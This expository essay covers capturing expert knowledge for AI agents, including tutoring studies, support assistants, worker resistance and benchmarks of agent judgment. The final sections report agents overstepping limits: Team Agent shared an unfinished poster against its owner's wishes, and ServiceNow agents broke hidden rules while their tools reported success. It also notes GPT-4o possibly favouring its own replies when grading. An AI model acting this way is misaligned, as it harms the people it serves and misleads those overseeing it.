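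Cho and colleagues compared these with guidance that GPT-4o wrote without reading any conversations, and with a version based on the conversations but limited to three steps. In one experiment, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. In another, 456 people with no math tutoring experience studied one kind of guidance, or none, and each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. It also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

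| Guidance | Gain in the model's replies over no guidance | Novices' average score below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| From the model alone | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| From 320 conversations | 0.716 | -0.088 |
| From 320 conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with guidance from the conversations than from the interviews. The conversations also narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the interviews did. With the conversations, novices scored slightly above the experts, although the difference was not significant.

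Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can say, as Polanyi held, and that a model can recover some of this unstated knowledge from what experts do. The scores only weakly support this conclusion.

### What the tutoring scores measured

Most of the advantage over the interviews was in tone. The model's replies improved by 0.448 points on caring, which was statistically significant, and by 0.170 on usefulness, which was not. For novices, the gap in caring narrowed by 0.818 points, and the difference in usefulness was again not significant. About 60% of the replies by novices who used guidance from the conversations began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for novices who used guidance from the model alone.

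The expert tutors' framework does include encouragement, but only as two items in long menus: "Encourage the student" among the strategies and "Motivate the student" among the intentions. GPT-4o's guidance tells the tutor to begin the reply by acknowledging the child's effort, which a novice can do at once. The two sets of guidance therefore differed in form (categories or instructions) as well as in source (interviews or records). When the researchers limited the model's guidance to three steps, it no longer helped novices more than the interviews did.

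Georgia Highlands College and the University of Michigan have web pages with general, human-written tips on how tutors in any subject can correct students. With either set of tips, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall as with the guidance from conversations. The guidance from conversations made the replies more useful, by 0.404 and 0.603 points. It also beat both web pages overall when the researchers used retrieval to give the model all 420 conversations in their training set. The records probably contributed something about teaching math, but much of the total score came from advice that anyone could find online.

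GPT-4o also extracted the guidance, wrote many of the replies and scored them all. It scored its own replies 0.675 points higher than those of the expert teachers whose work the guidance came from. The guidance might make a model better than the experts, or GPT-4o might give higher scores to replies that always include praise.

Cho and colleagues checked the scoring in several ways. Another company's model, Grok 4 Fast, produced similar results. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), so the scores are a less reliable guide to usefulness. They did not measure whether children learned more.

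The researchers repeated the experiment using two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, for every step. Guidance from the conversations again beat guidance from the interviews, but it did not significantly beat guidance the same models wrote without reading any conversations. These newer models may already have known what the records could teach about helping a child with arithmetic. Records of local work, such as work on one plant's pump, may be more useful than this experiment suggests, because the models could not already know what they contain.

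The method is still attractive because it produces text. The veteran could read the steps a model had extracted from her logs and cross out the wrong ones, which might be easier than writing the steps herself. The plant could then put the remaining steps in a skill.

### Fine-tuning on an expert's actions

Fine-tuning skips the written guidance. In its simplest form, it starts from pairs of a situation and the action that the expert took. For each pair, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss:

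loss = -ln p(expert's action | situation)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the expert's action, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that on a freezing morning the model gives "restart" a probability of 0.7, "call maintenance" 0.2 and "ask the supervisor" 0.1. The veteran called maintenance, so the loss is -ln 0.2, or 1.61. The training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. If the probability of calling maintenance rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. Repeating this over thousands of pairs makes the model act more like the veteran in situations like those she faced.

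An organization can also train a model using scoring criteria that experts have written. The model attempts a task several times, and a person or another model scores each attempt. For the pump, an attempt might earn three points for checking the housing for ice and two for waiting until maintenance answers. If four attempts score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average is 3, so training makes the actions in the two above-average attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely.

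With criteria, the model can practice on situations the expert never met and may find a better method than hers. But she has to write the criteria, which again requires her to put what she knows into words. The surgeons in the neck-operation study left out most of the decisions when they taught, and any criteria they wrote would probably have the same gaps.

### How small errors add up

A model trained on an expert's actions will sometimes choose differently from the expert. Suppose it takes the right action 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others. Its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95%.

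An agent's mistakes tend to lead to more mistakes. The veteran seldom restarted an iced pump, so her logs contain few examples of what to do next. An agent that restarts one faces a situation its training hardly covered, and it is more likely to go wrong again. If the agent recovers after every mistake, it gets an average of only half a step wrong in 50. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and the average is about 11.

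The usual remedy is to let the agent act, ask the expert what she would have done in the situations it reached, and add her answers to the training data. DAgger, from 2011, is a well-known version. Experts using MOLE and ripple-down rules also corrected a program's mistakes on particular cases. Training an agent this way at the plant would take a simulator and some of the veteran's time before she retired.

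### What the records leave out

A log shows what the veteran did, but usually not why. Suppose maintenance was closed on Sundays, so on freezing Sundays she waited an hour, checked the housing by hand and then restarted the pump. If the log accurately records the restart but omits the wait and the check, a model trained on it could reproduce the log correctly and still learn that ice is harmless on Sundays.

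The log also doesn't record the sound of the motor. A mild morning when she called maintenance because of that sound looks just like dozens of others when she restarted the pump, so training on the log can't teach a model to tell them apart.

If the plant used a microphone to record the motor along with the veteran's decisions, a model might learn which sounds came before her calls to maintenance, although she could never describe them. The best reason to learn from records is that it offers a way to copy part of a tacit skill without putting it into words. The model would need many examples, and the recording would have to contain the signal she relied on. If that was the vibration in the handrail, the microphone might miss it.

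Emergencies are rare in the logs, partly because the veteran was good at preventing them. Suppose that in twenty years she dealt with 2,000 cleared alarms and four cases in which the tank nearly overflowed while maintenance was unreachable. A model could get all four emergencies wrong and still match her decisions 99.8% of the time. The plant could count the rare cases more heavily in training, but four examples give little evidence of how she would handle a fifth that differed from them.

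### An assistant trained on support chats

Customer support suits this kind of training better than the pump example does. Companies keep millions of chats, nearly everything the worker knows about the customer's problem is in the text, and the company can usually tell whether the worker solved it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses.

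An AI firm had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on past chats labeled with results such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. It gave more weight in training to chats by top performers. The firm hoped the model would learn things that are hard to write down, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. The worker could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

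Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase came mostly from speed, because the share of problems they solved barely changed. The gains depended heavily on skill and experience:

| Group of workers | Change in problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | 36% more |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | About 0.7 more |
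| More than one year in the job | No effect |

New workers with the assistant performed as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. The most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems when they had the assistant, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the recommended replies distracted these workers, or that they accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

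Managers chose who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomized experiment. The researchers compared each worker's results before and after they got the assistant, and used workers who did not yet have it to account for other changes over time. Several alternative methods gave similar results.

The assistant sometimes failed for minutes or hours because of technical faults, which let the researchers check whether workers had learned from using it. During these outages, workers finished chats faster than they had before they first got the assistant. The improvement was small after one month of use and larger after three. It appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, this is the pattern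 one would expect if workers had learned some of the skill themselves.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare topics, where it cut the length of a chat by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common topics and 11% for the rarest. Workers already knew how to handle common problems. For some rare topics, the assistant had too few past chats to learn from and made no suggestion. An agent at the water plant should also make no suggestion when a morning's conditions are unlike any in the logs.

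These results don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the top performers' chats, because no group of workers used GPT-3 without the fine-tuning. Even an ordinary model could have helped them write fluent English or find a document. Less skilled workers did begin to write more like skilled ones after they got the assistant, which hints that the chats helped. Workers also checked everything the assistant wrote and adopted only 38% of its suggestions on average, whereas an agent working alone would have sent them all.

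### The trial at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of a similar assistant at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. It used Alibaba's Qwen models and other algorithms fine-tuned for customer support on data that included past chats and order details. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave it to about half of 5,940 support workers, all in their first year.

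Workers with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average customer rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. They used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats. Adjusting for this, Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat would have raised ratings by 0.184 points. But about 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, and the assistant did not significantly change that share.

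The workers with the lowest ratings before the trial gained the most. Ratings fell for the top fifth, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Workers at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from a conversation when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. This randomized trial found much the same pattern among the best workers as Brynjolfsson and colleagues had.

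The tutoring experiment and both support studies found clearer gains in speed or manner than in how well people solved the underlying problem. A model can easily learn a friendly opening because it appears in thousands of records and works in nearly all of them. But the right diagnosis depends on the case, and the record may omit the details that decided it.

### Recording the expert's reasoning

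To get the missing reasons, Zou and Xu (2026) propose in *BC Protocol* to record experts while they explain their judgments to someone who keeps questioning them. They argue that an expert writing alone skips steps that seem obvious to her. Instead, she talks with a knowledge engineer chosen for the ability to challenge her, who might ask what she would decide if one detail were different. The pair then turn the transcript into written examples of reasoning for fine-tuning. Zou and Xu estimate that an hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 examples.

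They tested the method on judgments about fiction. They compared 20 examples from dialogue with 20 that the same expert had written alone, and three language models rated all 40 on five qualities, with the source of each example hidden. The dialogues averaged 4.80 for the naturalness of the reasoning, against 1.30 for the solo texts. The dialogues also scored somewhat higher for completeness and for considering alternatives, but not significantly. The solo texts scored significantly higher for the amount of information relative to their length.

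This is weak evidence that the method captures more of what an expert knows. A transcript of two people thinking aloud will almost always sound more natural than an essay. Zou and Xu were themselves the pair in the experiment, so the results may depend on how well they work together. The experiment also compared only the texts, not the performance of models trained on them. The reasons an expert gives under questioning may still not be the ones she acted on, as knowledge engineers had already learned from interviews.

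The questions about changed details may be the most useful part. The plant's logs contain only a handful of near-floods, but a colleague could ask the veteran about fifty imaginary ones in an afternoon. What if maintenance doesn't answer and the tank is 80% full? What if the pump failed last week? Without hearing the motor, she could only guess what she would do, but the logs contain nothing better. Her answers would also show how she weighs a damaged pump against a flood, which the crew might never have discussed.

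### When the work or the model changes

If a fitter moves the dripping pipe and the pump becomes safe to restart in frost, somebody can update the skill in a minute by deleting a step. Nobody can edit a fine-tuned model this way, because the old practice is spread across its weights.

Adding new records to the old ones isn't enough. Say the logs contain 57 freezing mornings on which the veteran called maintenance and three since October on which staff restarted the pump. If the logs don't mention the pipe, only the date separates the old mornings from the new ones. A model that ignores the date and fits these records well will still give calling maintenance a 95% probability (57 of 60). The plant would have to remove the old cases or add the position of the pipe to each one, then retrain the model and retest it on other jobs, since training for one task can change how a model performs on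 another.

A new base model brings a similar cost. The adjustments from fine-tuning fit one particular model, and the company can't simply move them to its successor. It can repeat the training with the records and scoring criteria it has kept, but it has to pay for that and for another round of tests. A skill is also worth retesting with a new model, but its text carries over. Companies that want to use each new generation of models therefore have a strong reason to keep knowledge in text wherever text works.

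Regular retraining is possible when a vendor does it as a business. The AI firm in the customer support study updated its model as more workers joined, and those who started with a newer version gained about as much in their first month as earlier users had. The best workers came to follow the suggestions more often, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these workers' chats increasingly contain the assistant's own words over time, later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from.

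Neither support study compared fine-tuning with cheaper alternatives, such as giving the same model similar past chats through retrieval or a skill written from them. Cho and colleagues found that their guidance worked about equally well whether GPT-4o had read the conversations in one input or searched them, but they didn't fine-tune a model on them. A fair comparison would give each method the same base model and company records and test the results on new cases. It would then change one of the company's practices and measure how much work it took to make each version correct again.

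Without such a comparison, the water plant has to decide case by case. The position of the pipe, the phone number for maintenance and the rule about frost can each change in a day and fit in a sentence, so they belong in text. Fine-tuning makes more sense for something that stays the same for years, that the plant can record many times and that nobody can describe, such as how a failing motor sounds.

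## Workers' willingness to share expertise and the training of new experts

Every method of passing on the veteran's knowledge depends on her cooperation. She retires in ten months, so she gives up little more than some hours by helping. A 40-year-old operator who knows the same pump risks more. If he teaches an agent what he knows, the plant needs him less, and it can keep using what he taught the agent even if it later lets him go.

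Management researchers call knowledge sharing a social dilemma because the organization does best if everyone shares, but each person may do better by holding back. Szulanski found that the source's motivation mattered little once two units had agreed to a transfer, but the recipients in his cases were people, who can return a favor or speak well of the person who helped. An AI agent can do neither, and one copy of a worker's knowledge can serve every site at once.

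### What 61 professionals agreed to release

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people share less with AI than with other people. They recruited 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing, and gave each a simulated problem from their own field. The human resources staff, for example, had to respond to an employee who complained about a manager but did not want the complaint filed or disclosed. Participants wrote what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model then extracted about 15 points of knowledge from each participant's responses and presented them as a draft skill, which the participant could correct.

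Participants next decided whether a company could store the material for reuse. The researchers told 30 of them, chosen at random, that AI systems would use it, and told the other 31 that human professionals would. They then asked the same question about an actual public repository. In the table, people who refused altogether count as releasing nothing.

| Decision | Reuse by AI | Reuse by people |
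|---|---|---|
| Agreed to release something to the company (scenario) | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| Agreed to release something to the public repository (real) | 60.0% | 90.3% |
| Released their answer to the problem publicly | 40.0% | 77.4% |
| Released their written reasoning publicly | 43.3% | 83.9% |

Most of the gap came from people who refused to share anything with AI. Those who agreed to company reuse chose similar material for either recipient. In both groups, they shared conversations least often, about 64% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for written answers and reasoning. Some participants thought the conversations were too private or feared that a stranger would misread them.

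The two groups differed more in their reasons. On a seven-point scale, people in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07, against 3.10) and to have less control over how their knowledge would be interpreted. Five of them mentioned being replaced, compared with one person in the other group. The AI group also mentioned helping others half as often. People in both groups worried that their advice would lose its context, a reasonable fear given what happened to MYCIN's rule about tetracycline.

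Participants in the AI group said they would be more willing to share if they received credit and could correct or withdraw their contributions. These conditions mattered less to the other group. Some people wanted their name on the material and others wanted to stay anonymous, so an employer would have to offer a choice.

The sample is so small that if one more person in the AI group had agreed to company reuse, that difference would have just missed statistical significance. The public decision is stronger evidence, because the gap was larger and the release was real. But participants were giving away an hour's work on an invented case, and the researchers had paid them $10 for it. People may be less willing to share twenty years of experience, or their employer may give them no choice. The researchers also described the recipient only as "AI systems", so the results can't show whether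 people object more to training a model than to letting an agent read a skill.

### Bargaining over what workers know

In *Labor as Capital*, a 2026 working paper, Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li attribute workers' reluctance to share expertise to bargaining power. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of their evidence, *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the workers surveyed reported a great deal of valuable knowledge that was not in any company document. They also thought they could largely control how much of it their employers saw, for instance by documenting less carefully or talking outside monitored channels.

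The economists then ran an experiment with 971 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, including their answers to surveys like this one. The others watched a similar video that did not mention AI training. When the researchers offered $10 for each person's past survey data, 41% of the first group refused, compared with 25% of the second. The first group was also less willing to take future surveys at the usual pay.

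These people gave up real money, which is more convincing than a rating on a seven-point scale. But survey answers are not professional expertise, and the video may have made people worry about privacy rather than their future wages.

In the economists' model, workers withhold knowledge because they expect the resulting AI to weaken their position later. Withholding makes sense for each worker but leaves the company with lower productivity and worse AI. Giving each worker ownership of their own data does not solve the problem, because one worker's data can often substitute for another's.

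Suppose two operators know the same things about the pump, and an agent with that knowledge would save the plant $50,000. The plant needs only one of them to sell, so it can offer the first operator $5,000 and point out that the second might accept. If the first refuses and the second sells, the first gets nothing, and the plant needs him less anyway. If they bargain together, the plant can't buy the knowledge from one without the other's agreement, and they might get half the savings. The model therefore supports collective ownership, although most workers in the survey preferred to own their data individually. The argument is weaker for someone like the veteran, because her colleagues can't sell what only she knows.

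Credit might persuade people to share their expertise when a small payment does not. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) is a registered trial at a large consulting firm that invites about 5,000 employees to build agents trained on their own knowledge. Employees in half the teams can earn recognition, promotion opportunities and rights they can take with them if they leave. The main outcome is whether employees sign up, but signing up would not show that an employee had given the agent her best knowledge. The trial has no reported results yet.

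### Colleague Skill and its opponents

In China this conflict became public in the spring of 2026. At the end of March, Zhou Tianyi, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released a free program called Colleague Skill. He built it on a whim in under four hours, according to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, a report in the South China Morning Post. Zhou described the program as help for when a colleague quits and leaves a pile of neglected documents, and he promised the colleague "cyber-immortality". The program spread as a meme among young workers already worried about their jobs.

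The program works, at least in the sense that it produces a skill, and *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how. A user supplies a person's chat logs, documents, emails or screenshots. A language model then writes one file about how the person works, such as what she checks first when reviewing code, and another about how she communicates. An agent can load both files or only the first. If a user objects that "she would push back here", the program revises the skill and keeps the old version.

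Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the result reproduces a person or improves anyone's work, and they have not tested either. The program would capture the veteran's line in the shift log about P3 and the drip, and perhaps her habit of being curt with people who ask twice.

*AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) describes a gaming media company in Shandong that made an AI version of an employee, with his consent, after he resigned. It answers routine questions, organizes spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations, but a source at the company said it was not as smart as he was. For *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han interviewed an intern at a large technology company who had to hand over AI skills when her internship ended, and a former video editor who found that her old employer had used a clone of her voice in advertisements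 without her consent. These are individual reports, many of them anonymous, so they don't show how common such practices are.

Within days of Colleague Skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager, released a tool called anti-distillation skill. Employees run a document through the tool before submitting the document to their company. The tool removes the useful knowledge, leaves text that looks professional, and saves the original for the employee. China Daily tested it on advice to open a feature with a character in a specific scene and let the character's words or decision reveal the larger theme. The tool replaced this with a statement that a feature can open in various ways, depending on the effect the writer wants.

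Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide what knowledge to share. They hand over standard procedures and withhold the knowledge that is hardest to replace, such as critical judgment.

### Meta's recordings

Meta tried to collect employees' knowledge without asking them to write it down. In April 2026 it told them that it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. The company said its models were good at coding but still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Recordings suit this purpose because few people could describe how they use a mouse. But the recordings, like the plant's logs, leave out the reasons for a decision.

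Meta's employees could not opt out of the recording program at first. They feared that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some thought they were training their replacements. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that Meta had also announced plans to cut about 10% of its workforce. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, an engineer found that staff across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the program.

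The program was still suspended in September. Meta said that participation would be optional if the program returned, but did not say whether it had trained any model on the data. By collecting the recordings without consent, the company lost a good deal of its employees' trust, which it will need if it ever wants them to explain their decisions.

### Ownership, pay and responsibility

Employers have good reasons to want this knowledge. They paid for the work that produced it, often trained the person who did it, and have to keep serving customers after that person leaves. An engineer at a Seattle cloud company told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its shared code-review experience into skills for first checks. He saw this as preserving the team's knowledge rather than copying a person.

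Workers reply that they sold their labor for a period, not the ability they take to their next job. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Hou cites, distinguishes data about the work, which a company may own, from the broader abilities a person builds over years. Chen Tianhao, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese (2026) that tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the worker and that contracts should state who may use it.

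The plant has a strong claim to undocumented facts about its own equipment, such as a pipe dripping on the sensor. But the veteran's ability to hear that a motor is failing is tacit knowledge, which she could use at any plant. A model trained on recordings of the motor and her decisions would copy some of that ability, and neither side's argument clearly settles who should own the model.

Current law protects workers less than it seems to. *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning* (Chen, 2026) describes workers' rights under privacy, copyright, trade secret, publicity and contract law as a "rights mirage", because each area of law offers some protection on paper but little control in practice. Yu Zehui, a lawyer quoted by Luo and colleagues, says that a clause giving the company all work products does not let it use an employee's personal traits in AI forever. But former employees have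 lost access to the company's systems and can rarely prove what it used. *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that a Hangzhou court awarded 261,000 yuan (about $38,300) to a worker in a dispute over a 40% pay cut and dismissal that the employer had justified by AI. The ruling limits how an employer may treat staff after automating their work, but does not settle who owns the knowledge they gave the AI.

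Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences supports "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their skills produce. That share would be hard to measure, because a skill may combine one operator's warning, a fitter's correction and a manual, and the floods it prevents never appear in the accounts. A fixed payment for each accepted contribution would be easier to run, but Xerox avoided paying for tips partly because it feared getting many poor ones.

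Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, also ask who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. People may take the agent's advice as the veteran's own, although she can no longer correct it. Suppose somebody moves the pipe, nobody updates the skill, and the agent waits for maintenance while the tank overflows. It would be unfair to blame her for a warning that was right when she gave it. The plant should bear most of the responsibility, because it chose to keep using the skill and only the plant can check it.

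### What diluted knowledge does to an agent

A diluted pump skill might tell the agent to consider weather conditions and consult the appropriate team when necessary. A language model could have written that advice, so the skill is almost certainly useless by the test in *The Great Agent Skills Land Grab*. The agent would probably restart an iced pump, just as it would with only the manual. But managers would see a completed skill in the collection and might let the veteran go without arranging for anyone to shadow her.

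Partial knowledge can be worse than none. A worker who follows the advice of keep-a-hand.skill gives the agent the procedure but withholds the exceptions, so the agent confidently applies the procedure in cases where an expert would have stopped. XCON's early rules similarly handled the basic task but not the special situations. And if a crew discusses a pump only over lunch, nothing they say reaches the agent.

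A reviewer who does not know the pump can't spot dilution by reading the skill, because everything in it is correct. Running the agent on recorded mornings, with and without the skill, would work better, but the person best able to say what the right decisions were may be the one who diluted the skill. None of the studies described here has measured how much worse agents perform when given deliberately weakened material.

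### Losing practice

Even if every current expert shares everything, the plant will need new ones. Experts learn judgment largely from ordinary cases. The veteran could hear that something was wrong with the motor because she had heard it run normally many times. If the agent handles every routine restart, the new operator works with the pump only when something unusual has happened, and he has no experience of normal restarts to compare it with.

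The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must then take over in the hardest situations without regular practice. She also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which later generations will lack.

Matthew Beane found something similar in operating rooms. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed surgery at five sites over two years and then interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part and gradually does more. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the whole operation, and trainees spent much of their time watching. Only a minority became competent, by specializing early, practicing on simulators,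 studying videos, and operating near the limit of their ability with less supervision than the rules required.

The trainees Beane studied lost practice because the expert could work faster without them. The same reason would apply to AI agents, so his evidence is relevant even though the robots he studied did not make decisions. Interviews and observation can't measure precisely how much skill was lost. A hospital can preserve trainees' practice by reserving part of each operation for them, but the operation then takes longer.

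Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors instead of trainees. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and worked at four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. When working without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centers introduced it and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The researchers suggest that relying on the AI had made the doctors less attentive without it.

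Other changes could explain the drop. The study was observational and had no comparison centers that never used AI. The centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. A fall within three months also looks more like a change in attention than the loss of a skill built over years. The result justifies a randomized trial but does not show that AI makes experts worse.

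In a randomized experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library they did not know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Some developers with the assistant still scored well, mainly those who asked it for explanations and not just code. One short session can't show what happens over a career, but the result suggests that people can finish work without learning how to do it.

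The customer support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, by contrast, seem to have learned from their assistant. They read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, so they kept practicing the decision and saw good examples. A new operator who is told only that the agent has restarted the pump gets no such practice or examples.

The water plant could keep that practice by having the new operator write down his own decision before he sees the agent's, which takes a minute or two. While the veteran is still there, she can judge the cases where he and the agent disagree, which teaches him and corrects the agent. He should also restart the pump himself on some ordinary mornings to learn how it normally sounds.

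Employers pay for these arrangements now, but the benefit comes years later, perhaps to another company. An operator who has learned to judge the pump can take a job at another plant, which gets a trained person without paying for the training. Employers therefore face their own version of the workers' dilemma, and each may prefer to let agents do the routine work and hire experts whom somebody else has trained. If most do, fewer people will be able to notice when an agent is wrong, and methods such as ripple-down rules depend on someone noticing.

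## Testing whether an agent has operational judgment

Most tests of AI agents count how many tasks an agent finishes. This count is useful for comparing models but is weak evidence of operational judgment, because the agent usually receives the rules along with the task and rarely meets a case where it should break one. Suppose the water plant's manual says to restart the pump after a cleared alarm, but one in fifty cleared alarms calls for something else. An agent that always restarts the pump scores 98%, about the same as an agent that handles every exception well but makes a mistake in 2% of ordinary cases.

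Even a test built around decisions may not show whether an agent knows when to set aside a rule. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. In 100 of the 300 tasks, finance, legal and procurement agents decide whether a request complies with policy. The researchers used language models to extract 290 rules from the software company GitLab's handbook and from European data-protection law, and a program worked out the correct decision from those rules. They also deleted information from some requests to see whether the agents would notice, which tests part of knowing when to ask. But the correct decision always follows from a written rule, so an agent could get full marks without ever making an exception to a rule that applies.

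### Team Agent and unwritten rules

Agents in real workplaces also have to follow rules that nobody has given them. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, examined how more than 20 teams at a large technology company worked with an agent called Team Agent. It joined their group chats, read their shared documents, filed bug reports and scheduled meetings, often without being asked. Over five months it wrote more than 11,000 responses. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, chosen to include both fans and critics of the agent.

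Team Agent treated every file in a team's folder as equally current. It quoted old or speculative notes as if the team had agreed on them, and when two versions of a document differed, it reported a contradiction. One morning, developers found a string of notifications about things that were supposedly wrong or out of date, and lost time checking them. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.

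It also misread the hierarchy. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 bug reports, although an executive would not normally be among the first to respond to a bug.

Another employee had put an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the employee said it looked good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster. The agent had permission to open the file, but the employee did not want anyone to see the poster yet.

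A team could prevent some of these mistakes by writing down one sentence of undocumented knowledge, such as "Don't tag the vice president in bug reports". Deciding what to share is harder, and one participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell what they should keep within the team. Team Agent's developers had programmed it not to use private conversations in group chats. This protected privacy, but it also meant that a manager could not privately give the agent useful background for those chats. In the case of the poster, the agent could have asked the owner, so it did not need a general rule about sharing.

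Team Agent did better when it could rely on something it could count. When two people were dominating a 1,500-person channel, it politely moved them to a side thread. But it interrupted a productive debate to suggest a meeting, because it mistook the debate for a conflict.

The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. They rely on what people remembered, and all the participants worked at one company whose staff like to experiment with AI. Some of Team Agent's builders co-wrote the study, although they did not conduct the interviews or see the raw data.

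### When a permitted action breaks a rule

Team Agent's users could see its mistakes, but an agent working in a company's databases can break a rule without any visible sign. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and IT requests. The test version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are programs that run automatically when certain records change. The agents could not see how these worked.

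In one example, the agent has to assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to a user. It knows that nobody may receive equipment above their clearance level, and the user has exactly the clearance that D and E require. But D is the user's fourth piece of equipment, and a hidden workflow lowers the clearance of anyone who has more than three. The agent therefore breaks the rule when it assigns E. The drop in clearance also triggers another workflow, which removes equipment the user is no longer cleared to hold. The agent sees only two messages reporting that its assignments succeeded.

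The researchers wrote 50 tasks of this kind, which took 13 actions on average. They ran each task in two ways. In one, the agent saw only its tools' normal responses. In the other, it also saw a log of every relevant database change, including those the workflows made. The table shows how often each model reached the goal, and how often it did so without breaking a rule.

| Model | Reached goal, normal responses | Without breaking a rule | Reached goal, with change log | Without breaking a rule |
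|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With normal responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of those 16. Counting only finished tasks would have missed these violations. The change log helped every model, but even the best model reached the goal without a violation less than a third of the time. The logs were long, and the agents often lost track of what had changed.

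In some tasks, the rules made the goal impossible. The researchers had told the agents to report such cases, but no model correctly identified any of them. The agents also had instructions to follow the listed steps closely and in order, which may have discouraged them from stopping.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The 50 tasks are variations on only ten situations, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between finishing a task and finishing it properly is large enough to take seriously. An agent at the water plant could have a similar problem if restarting the pump automatically closed a valve elsewhere and its tools showed only that the pump was running.

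### Three different failures

An agent can fail because it does not know a norm, does not see that the norm applies, or knows the norm and acts against it anyway. These failures may look the same but need different remedies.

Team Agent apparently did not know that vice presidents don't handle bug reports, a fact somebody could tell it. The agents in Gupta and colleagues' example knew the clearance rule but did not see that assigning E would break it, so repeating the rule would not have helped. They needed to know about the hidden workflow or to check the user's clearance again before the next assignment.

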